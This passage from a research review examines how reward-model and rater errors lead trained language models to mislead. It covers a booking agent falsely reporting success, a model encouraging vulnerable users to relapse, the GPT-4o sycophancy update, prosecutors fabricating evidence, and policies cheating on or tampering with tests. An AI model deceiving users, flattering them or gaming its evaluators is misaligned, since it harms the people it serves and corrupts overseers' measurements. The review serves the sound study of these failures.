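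The original team defended its design in a written reply. It had withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. It still considered the deception unintended, because it hadn't prompted the policy to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. It also said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may face the same problem. But it accepted that the line between unintended and intended deception is debatable.

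The point about busy raters is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can still search for a quotation or read the most relevant page, whereas a model without the passage can do neither. The raters whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model hadn't seen the whole passage, but they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The reward model was therefore more limited than the raters it was supposed to represent.

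People did accept more of the trained policies' mistakes, and these faults don't make the measured error rates wrong. But the faults removed most of the reward for being right, which limits what we can conclude about RLHF in general.

### When misleading answers pay

A policy can gain approval by being right more often or by being more convincing. If $a$ is again its accuracy, and $H$ and $F$ are the evaluator's approval rates for correct and wrong outputs, the overall approval rate is $aH + (1-a)F$. Small changes in the policy therefore raise it by about

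$$(H-F)\,\Delta a \;+\; a\,\Delta H \;+\; (1-a)\,\Delta F$$

The first term is the gain from being right more often. The other two are the gains from making correct outputs and wrong outputs more convincing.

The original reading setup made the first term tiny in two ways. The policy couldn't do much to raise $a$ because it rarely saw the relevant text, and the reward model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, so $H$ and $F$ were nearly equal. The corrected setup removed both obstacles, and the policy became much more accurate. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that a policy gains from misleading answers when it can't find the correct ones or when correct answers aren't recognized.

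The control supports this explanation, since the reading policy did become more accurate when the reward was true correctness. If that run used the same shortened passages, some improvement must have been possible, and part of the problem was that the reward model couldn't detect it.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, and the evaluator approves 80% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones. Raising accuracy by 20 points would raise the overall approval rate by 6 points. A more convincing style that made the evaluator 10 points more likely to approve both correct and wrong outputs would raise it by 10 points, and might be much easier to learn. If the evaluator instead approved 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy would raise the approval rate by 16 points. So a policy may learn to mislead even when it could learn to be correct, if its evaluator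 is poor enough.

Real training pipelines probably don't meet this condition on most of their tasks. Chandna and colleagues would count the missing text as a major bug in a commercial pipeline, and current models can read inputs far longer than these passages. Developers also have a good reason to remove questions that the policy can't answer, because training on them wastes computing power.

But a pipeline can meet the condition on some tasks without anyone intending it. A coding task may be impossible because its tests contain a mistake. A tool may fail, or a research question may be too hard for both the policy and the rater. The developers' reports cited earlier show that models sometimes cheat or falsely claim success on impossible coding tasks. A rise in average accuracy, such as the one from 49% to 72%, wouldn't rule out more misleading answers on tasks like these.

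### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

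In other scenarios, a good answer was available but some users preferred a bad one. For example, simulated users tempted to relapse into drug use gave positive feedback when the model encouraged them to do it. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond this way and gave the model background information about each user. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This would be hard to detect from average ratings, and the trained model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

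Adding safety data to the training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

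No real person took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general. Paid raters also differ from users, because a model usually has no information about which rater will judge its output and can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. A user's messages contain much more information about that user, so a model can adapt to that person's weaknesses. Carroll, who worked on both this study and the re-examination, considers optimization for users' feedback a demonstrated problem in deployed systems and doubts only how much the reading study shows about paid raters.

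The best-known case is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

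Most of the tests before release had looked good. They included offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. Within two days it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and the company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

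The A/B test judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this weakness. OpenAI's 2019 evaluation of its summaries had the same weakness, because the raters who had trained the copying policy also tested it. The expert testers noticed something wrong with the updated model because they judged it by a different standard.

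The GPT-4o case shows that a large developer can release a model whose responses have shifted toward winning approval at the expense of quality. It doesn't provide a rater error rate, because OpenAI published no gold labels for the conversations. It also doesn't show how much of the shift came from user feedback, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

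### Human experiments since 2025

No human study published since 2025 appears to have measured rater error before and after training. The closest ones measure persuasion instead.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, reports three experiments with AI models on political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. To make some models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the AI model produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score, which is best-of-N sampling with opinion change as the target.

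The selection moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points on average for the open models, but by only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively, possibly because those models' replies were more alike and left less to choose from. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

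These results fit the pattern Wen and colleagues found, but someone who changes their mind about a political issue hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The experiments do show that selecting replies for their effect on real people can reduce accuracy, even when there are no missing passages or simulated users.

A smaller experiment found almost no effect from one form of preference training. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten disputed issues. One model had learned to imitate persuasive arguments, and another had received further training on pairs of more and less persuasive ones. The further training increased persuasiveness by 0.03 standard deviations, whereas imitation had increased it by 0.30 compared with an earlier stage of the same model.

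Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse, a clear gain from selection but not from imitation. Differences in method may explain this. Their reward model chose among the AI model's own replies, so it could pick the most persuasive ones. Dalmiere and colleagues trained on a fixed set of arguments from an earlier dataset, which offers less opportunity to discover new ways to persuade. Their result is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where a policy keeps trying new outputs.

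Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy to persuade an AI model instead of a person. The policy played a prosecutor in cases from a historical London court and earned a reward for making an AI juror more confident of the defendant's guilt. It had a fixed list of evidence, so another model could count the claims that went beyond it. When the juror started out doubtful, these fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps.

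Because the prosecutor couldn't switch sides, it again had few honest ways to succeed when the evidence was weak. Fabrication was also more common when the juror was harder to persuade. But logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so honest methods could earn rewards too. Wei and colleagues conclude that when the reward is based only on persuasion, training can favour whichever successful method is easiest to find.

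The researchers also asked the policy whether its fabricated claims were true. Later versions were worse at recognizing that the same claims were false, and all versions did worse when the question came in the middle of the trial. Some fabrications therefore seem to be mistakes the policy doesn't recognize, which may make them harder to detect by questioning it.

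## Telling selected errors from learned ones

When a trained policy makes mistakes that its evaluator approves, those mistakes may be selected or learned. *Selected* errors are ones the base policy already made, which training kept or made more common because they were rewarded. *Learned* errors are ones the base policy never made, which arose during training. A developer can find selected errors before training by checking which of the base policy's wrong outputs the evaluator approves, and can then repair the evaluator. Learned errors don't appear in any sample from the base policy, so the developer has to check for them during training.

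The line between selected and learned errors isn't sharp, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. In practice, "never made" means too rare to turn up in a sample. If a mistake doesn't occur in $n$ outputs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. For 4,000 outputs that is 0.075%, and a density ratio of 1,000 could still raise a mistake at that rate to 75% of outputs.

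The clearest evidence comes from automatic evaluators, because researchers can rerun them on any output and count their errors.

### Training with weak and strengthened tests

Zhang compared weak and strong tests as training rewards, using short Python exercises from the benchmark MBPP. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more. Zhang trained two versions of the same model on the same 250 exercises, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one version and the extra tests in the other, with everything else identical. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and each version trained for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and repeated the design with models of 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters.

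A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones counts as a false positive. Every false positive earns a reward, so the policy has an incentive to produce them. But false positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error.

An audit before training had predicted which exercises would produce the most false positives. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the base policy and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Ranking the exercises by this share gave a similar order to ranking them by false positives during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 exercises that the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the other 173.

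Some of these programs were correct, because the extra tests also contain mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives recorded for the main model and found that about 48% were truly wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 61%. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the checks exposed more faulty tests. For the two smaller models, the figures were 45% and 63%, but the 63% came from a less thorough check.

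Gupta and Joshi cite Zhang's experiment as a case where false positives inflated the training reward but hardly changed accuracy on other tests. On 292 exercises kept out of training, the version trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the true difference is probably below 0.75 points.

Zhang also sampled the untrained models again to look for 11 recurring mistakes. Among their programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 9 of the 11 mistakes were at least as common as they were after training. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one faulty program that passed the original tests. This evidence suggests that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones, although Zhang planned this part of the analysis after seeing the data.

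These experiments used small models, short exercises and fairly short runs. Training raised accuracy on the held-out exercises by only about 2 to 3 points, so it may not have changed the policy much. Zhang later trained the two smaller models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. For the 1-billion-parameter model, however, the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

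### Why approved errors can persist without growing

The exponential formula predicts much of this result. A test suite that only passes or fails programs gives every approved program the same reward. All approved outputs for a prompt then have the same density ratio, so the fraction of them that are wrong can't change. The table shows an invented example for one prompt.

| | Base policy | Odds of approval × 6 | Only approved outputs |
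|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Wrong but approved | 10% | 15% | 17% |
| Wrong and rejected | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 17% | 17% | 17% |

If training only removes outputs that the evaluator rejects, the policy can become more accurate while its false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves, climbs to 100%. This happens because the only mistakes left are the ones the evaluator misses. A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned new errors. A better sign is a rise in the share of approved outputs that are wrong, measured separately for each prompt. The overall share can rise just because training produces more approved outputs on hard prompts, where approved outputs are more often wrong.

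The formula assumes a KL penalty, which Zhang's runs didn't have. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training without one, for an evaluator that approves every correct output and some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of approved outputs that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the network's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, wrongly approved and rejected outputs. Then $q$ grows exactly when

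$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour approved errors over correct outputs. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so approved errors can speed up their own growth.

In the simplest case there is one output of each type, and each has its own adjustable parameter. The first term is then $-1$ and the second is $2q$, so errors' share of the approved outputs grows only if it is already more than half. In most of Zhang's exercises it was far below half. But a real network uses the same parameters for many outputs, so a habit learned on one prompt can spread to others. Errors that have an easily learned habit in common can then grow from a much smaller share.

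### Why random errors do little harm

Random errors, by contrast, average out over training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* describes experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on the same MBPP exercises. The researchers sometimes reversed every test result for a group of programs, and they picked new errors at random each time the model returned to an exercise.

GRPO compares the programs within a group, so reversing all their results reverses the update. If this happens with probability $p$, then, ignoring some details of the algorithm, the average update is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$ times the correct one. At $p = 15\%$, 70% of the learning signal remains. The factor $1 - 2p$ equals $J$ in Rad and colleagues' theory.

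The model's average score late in training was within 1 point of the error-free result at every tested error rate up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points. Errors in individual programs lowered the score more, because they change which programs in a group look best. Gupta and Joshi estimate that a 10% rate of these errors lowers the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

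The paper acknowledges that these experiments didn't include lasting blind spots, but it reports two runs in which an AI judge predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the true score then declined while the judge's reward rose. Each result comes from a single run.

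### Errors that multiply

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in their arithmetic checker that were as persistent as the gaps in Zhang's tests, but some of these errors spread to almost every output. A further experiment shows that sampling from the base policy could often have predicted this spread.

The researchers drew 10,240 outputs from a base model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. For each phrase, they calculated whether outputs containing it were more or less accurate than other outputs for the same question. They then trained about 60 models, each against a checker that approved any output containing one particular phrase. The table gives four of the results.

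| Phrase | Share of base outputs | Link with accuracy | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases from better-than-average answers spread until learning stalled, but the models stayed fairly accurate. Of the two phrases from worse-than-average answers, "Let me verify" died out as the model learned to answer correctly, because it was rare, while "Reason step by" was common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating the prompt's instructions instead of answering.

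A separate run supports the idea that a policy must already produce the rewarded output sometimes before training can reinforce it. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained normally against the checker that rewarded this word, although the same checker had ruined two base models. The reward's consistency also matters, since the base models didn't exploit the checker when it rewarded "python" only half the time.

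When the checker rejected every answer in English, the model OLMo began inserting repetitive English words, which made the language-detection software misidentify the language. This outcome would have been harder to foresee, because almost none of OLMo's early answers had passed the check and a small sample from the base policy would probably have missed the behavior.

AI judges that grade written answers are a more realistic case. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

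With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Part of the rise under the weak judge may have occurred because real progress had run out, since most new credits would then be mistakes or chance changes in the verdict. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the three models' scores had levelled off, so the policy was still gaining undeserved credit.

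The judge's mistakes became more frequent, but the kinds of mistake hardly changed, which suggests that training multiplied errors the judge was already making. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part criterion, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. However, the categories describe the judge's mistakes, not the policy's, so the policy may have found new ways to trigger familiar mistakes. Each setting also had only one run, and the reference verdicts came from AI models.

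A large gap between approval and correctness can arise without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge picked from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. All of these errors were selected, since the base policy had written every program.

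Zhou's training experiment on school mathematics may have taught the policy new errors rather than only selecting existing ones. After a round of training, three judges from different model families all accepted the policy's wrong answers to 255 questions where they hadn't all accepted its earlier answers. On 117 of these questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. Zhou concludes that training created the errors. But the comparison used only one answer per question from each version of the policy, and the base policy might have given equally convincing wrong answers on other attempts.

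Chance also affects the result. When Zhou repeated the training with Google's Gemma-3-12B in five runs that differed only in their random seed, the false positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. A developer who did only one run could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so any explanation for their results is an inference.

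Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the different results. Zhang's models were small, but Egashira and colleagues saw collapse at both 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same rise in errors with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters learned to satisfy an AI judge without writing better answers. A larger model may still produce exploits that a smaller one can't.

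The length of a run could matter more. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, some errors took over within 50 steps, and Zhang's runs lasted far longer than that. Other errors take longer to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that planted eight biases in AI judges. Policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. Some policies that evaluate themselves collapse only after about 1,000 steps, so 800 steps without growth can't rule out a later change.

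Task length is another possible explanation. Zhang's exercises need only short programs, whereas SpecBench found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests widened as programs got longer. Longer outputs leave more room for mistakes that the evaluator doesn't check for. None of the training experiments discussed here varied only task length.

Errors spread under the keyword checkers and AI judges but not under Zhang's tests. The most plausible explanation is that the evaluators differ in whether the same habit earns reward on many prompts. A gap in the tests for one exercise rewards specific wrong programs, which are useless on the next exercise. A keyword, a half-met criterion or a plausible tone can earn reward on almost any prompt, so the policy has many more chances to learn the habit. Researchers could test this explanation by planting equally frequent errors in evaluators,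 with either one shared trigger or triggers that differ from prompt to prompt.

If this explanation is right, Zhang's result is a poor guide to training on human ratings, because raters' preferences for long or assertive answers apply to many prompts, as the AI judges' weaknesses do.

### Comparing approved errors with the base policy's

Developers can check their own training run by comparing the errors that the evaluator approves before, during and after training.

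1. **Sample the base policy** on the training prompts, with the same instructions and sampling settings as in training. Score the outputs with the same evaluator, and keep a frozen copy of it for later.
2. **Get gold labels for approved outputs.** The training record isn't enough. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, outputs and verdicts would look exactly the same if every approved output were correct.
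3. **Sort the approved errors by kind.** For programs, this could be the wrong result that they return on a particular input. For written answers, it could be the reason an expert gives for rejecting them.
4. **Repeat the process** on the same prompts at several checkpoints and at the end of training.
5. **Compare the kinds of error and how common they are**, prompt by prompt where there are enough outputs.

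Suppose a developer does this for a coding model. The invented numbers below are counts per 1,000 approved programs.

| Mistake | Base policy | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on an empty list | 90 | 92 | 88 |
| Rounds in the wrong direction | 10 | 60 | 180 |
| Returns memorized test answers | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Training has not changed how often the empty-list mistake appears, but it has made the rounding mistake much more common. Both were visible before training, so the developer could have removed them then with better tests. The memorized answers may be a learned error. If the developer checked 3,000 approved base programs and found none with memorized answers, the base rate was probably below 1 in 1,000. The next step is to draw several hundred more base outputs on the prompts where memorized answers appeared. The base policy's probability of producing one exact program doesn't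 help much, because any particular long program is improbable.

Small samples can find most selected errors, but not all. Zhang's 16 programs per exercise missed false positives on 74 exercises that seemed clean, though including them barely changed the overall share of false positives. Small samples work worst on hard prompts. On one exercise, only one of 16 base programs passed the original tests, so the audit had almost nothing to examine. During training, more than half of the rewarded programs for that exercise were false positives.

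Even so, the audit can make repairs much less work. In Zhang's experiment, fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would have removed about half of the false positives.

The comparison takes more work with human raters because each extra output needs a verdict and a gold label. The human study by Wen and colleagues compared one answer per question from before and after training, so it can't show whether the base policy would sometimes have produced an equally convincing argument for the same wrong answer.

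The result also depends on which version of the model counts as the base policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned to imitate worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Sampling the models just before reinforcement learning might have revealed the cheating, while sampling them before the imitation stage might not have. Developers should therefore sample the version that enters reinforcement learning and check the example solutions it learned from.

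## Choosing how hard to optimize

A developer can reduce the damage by optimizing less, whether training makes existing errors more common or teaches new ones. The main ways to do this are to strengthen the KL penalty, train for less time or, for best-of-N, draw fewer samples. Each limits how far the policy can move, but doesn't determine whether it moves toward correct outputs or toward ones that raters misjudge.

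### What a KL limit permits

The coefficient $\tau$ penalizes moving away from the base policy but doesn't limit how far the policy can move, so developers who want a maximum distance can adjust $\tau$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

A limit on KL divergence does guarantee something about raters. Sorting outputs into two groups, those that raters misjudge and those they judge correctly, can't increase the divergence between two policies. If the rater error rate moves from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon'$ while the KL divergence stays below $K$, then

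$$\varepsilon' \ln\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon')\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon'}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; K$$

If the error rate starts at 11.5%, as in the plain-and-dense example, it can't exceed 28% at 0.1 nats, 52% at 0.5 nats or 72% at 1 nat. Above 2.2 nats, the inequality no longer rules out any error rate. Best-of-1,000 can reach about 6 nats, and reinforcement learning usually goes further.

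Raising the share of dense answers from 10% to 69% takes only about 1 nat of KL divergence, and correctness falls from 57% to 39%. Giving only dense answers takes $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. A tighter limit would prevent these changes, but it would also prevent useful ones. If the policy gave only the answers that were already correct, the KL divergence would be $\ln(1/0.57)$, or 0.56 nats. With the same divergence, the policy could make 52% of its answers dense. So any KL limit loose enough to allow the ideal improvement also allows this harmful change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) similarly proves that, in training with automatic checkers, any cap on a model's drift from human language also caps the reward it can earn.

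The penalty is also an average over prompts. A policy with an average divergence of 1 nat could diverge by 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest.

Experiments give limited support for the penalty as a safeguard. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It also raised the reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

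Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, omits it because such models have to move far from their starting point. The recipe rewards only final answers that a rule can check, so its argument for omitting the penalty doesn't apply to training on human ratings, which are a less reliable reward.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training. This lets learning continue but removes the limit on how far the policy can move in total. In the plain-and-dense example, three rounds of about 0.1 nats each could raise the dense share from 10% to 26%, then 47%, then 69%. The reported divergence would never exceed about 0.1 nats, although the policy would end up 1 nat from where it started. A developer who resets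 the reference should also keep measuring the distance from the original base policy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Dense answers are common enough that a policy can favour them while changing only a little. Kwa and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the outputs the reward model overrates are extremely rare but receive enormous scores.

Let $U$ be the reward model's score, $V$ the true value of an output, and $X = U - V$ the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Suppose a policy raises the total probability of outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$ and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average score rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of its outputs now scores above $t$. For large $t$, the cost is approximately

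$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

The table shows the cost of gaining at least about 10 points for one heavy tail and one light tail.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | KL if $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL if $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the light tail, the KL divergence needed for the gain stays near 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL divergence by shifting probability to rarer outputs with higher scores. By making $c$ large enough and $t$ much larger still, it can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. If true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is that small, so the policy is no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and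 colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might still improve true value. The theorem also requires scores with no effective upper limit, so an approval rate between 0 and 1 can't produce the effect, and capping the reward prevents it. But a cap can distort the goal when true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

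Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and weaker conditions aren't enough. Suppose scores are exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. Even if the noise averages zero and has light tails, it can be large enough that nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs, so selecting for high scores brings no gain in true value. The errors in the plain-and-dense example also depend on the kind of output, so light tails offer no protection there.

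Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text from a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked light-tailed, while the larger one's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the base policy but would score only about 0.02 higher on average. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

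In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy-tailed rewards by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept their order but greatly exaggerated the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards. The score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which weights large density ratios more heavily.

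Rényi divergence of order 2 equals $\ln C^2$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. For the earlier one-in-a-million outputs that rose to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats but the Rényi divergence is 4.6. For the move to 69% dense answers, the KL divergence is 1.0 and the Rényi divergence is 1.6. A Rényi penalty is therefore much better than a KL penalty at discouraging rare exploits, but only slightly better at discouraging a flaw that was already common.

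In a second experiment, the policy exploited a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. Under the KL penalty, the scores became heavy-tailed without any artificial transformation. A reward model that looks safe on ordinary text may stop looking safe once a policy exploits it. Both experiments measured quality with another reward model, so they can reveal only prediction errors.

### The number of samples in best-of-N

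Best-of-N can only select from outputs the base policy produces, which limits how often it can select one that raters misjudge. If raters misjudge 11.5% of base outputs, the chance that at least one of $N$ draws is misjudged is $1 - 0.885^N$, and the error rate after selection can't exceed that. The table applies this to the plain-and-dense example, with a reward model that detects only the type of answer.

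| | $N = 4$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense answers | 34% | 65% | 81% |
| Correct | 50% | 40% | 36% |
| Rater error rate | 22% | 36% | 44% |
| Highest possible rater error rate | 39% | 71% | 86% |
| KL by the standard formula (nats) | 0.64 | 1.40 | 1.84 |
| Actual KL (nats) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.42 |

The standard formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Many papers treat the formula for the KL divergence between the best-of-$N$ policy and the base policy as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The formula is close to the true value when no two different outputs have the same score and the base policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in $N$ draws. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$.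 For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

The formula is usually close for long answers if their scores differ, because long answers rarely repeat word for word. In the example it is too high because all dense answers tie. If the reward model added a tiny random amount to every score to break the ties, the KL divergence would rise to the formula's value, but the dense share, correctness and the error rate would stay the same. Two selection procedures can therefore do equal harm at different KL divergences.

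Best-of-N moves away from the base policy slowly, because doubling $N$ adds at most about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the gain in average score is bounded by a power of $\ln N$, which rules out the most extreme failures that Kwa and colleagues describe. Quality can still decline steadily under this bound, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar pattern in which quality rises and then falls as $N$ increases.

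Choosing $N$ well requires gold labels. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, which uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the $N$ at which average true quality stops rising. They argue that quality can turn at most once as $N$ grows. This holds if quality has a single peak or trough as the proxy score increases, but not in general. Suppose outputs are good only between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and above the 99.9th. The share of selected outputs that are good then rises to 61% at $N = 3$, falls to 7% at $N = 30$ and rises again to 63% at $N = 1{,}000$. Testing several values of $N$ is therefore safer than assuming a single turning point.

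Khalaf and colleagues also study *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the $N$ draws with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. With many draws, it approaches the exponential formula with $\beta = \lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$, the dense share would never exceed 33%, however large $N$ became. In one test, where they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once $N$ reached about 50. Results for robots were weaker. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four values of $\lambda$ at $N = 75$, and none was best for both task completion and safety under every type of scoring error.

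*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the score of any response that looks atypical. In its experiments, quality kept improving as $N$ grew. But dense answers already look typical, so they would probably keep their high scores.

### A penalty on a known flaw

If a developer knows which flaw the reward model favours, penalising that flaw can keep it from becoming more common without limiting the rest of the optimization. Shapira and colleagues work out such a penalty for sycophancy, after measuring how often reward models favour it.

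The experiment used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to correct the mistake. Reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, and the larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones.

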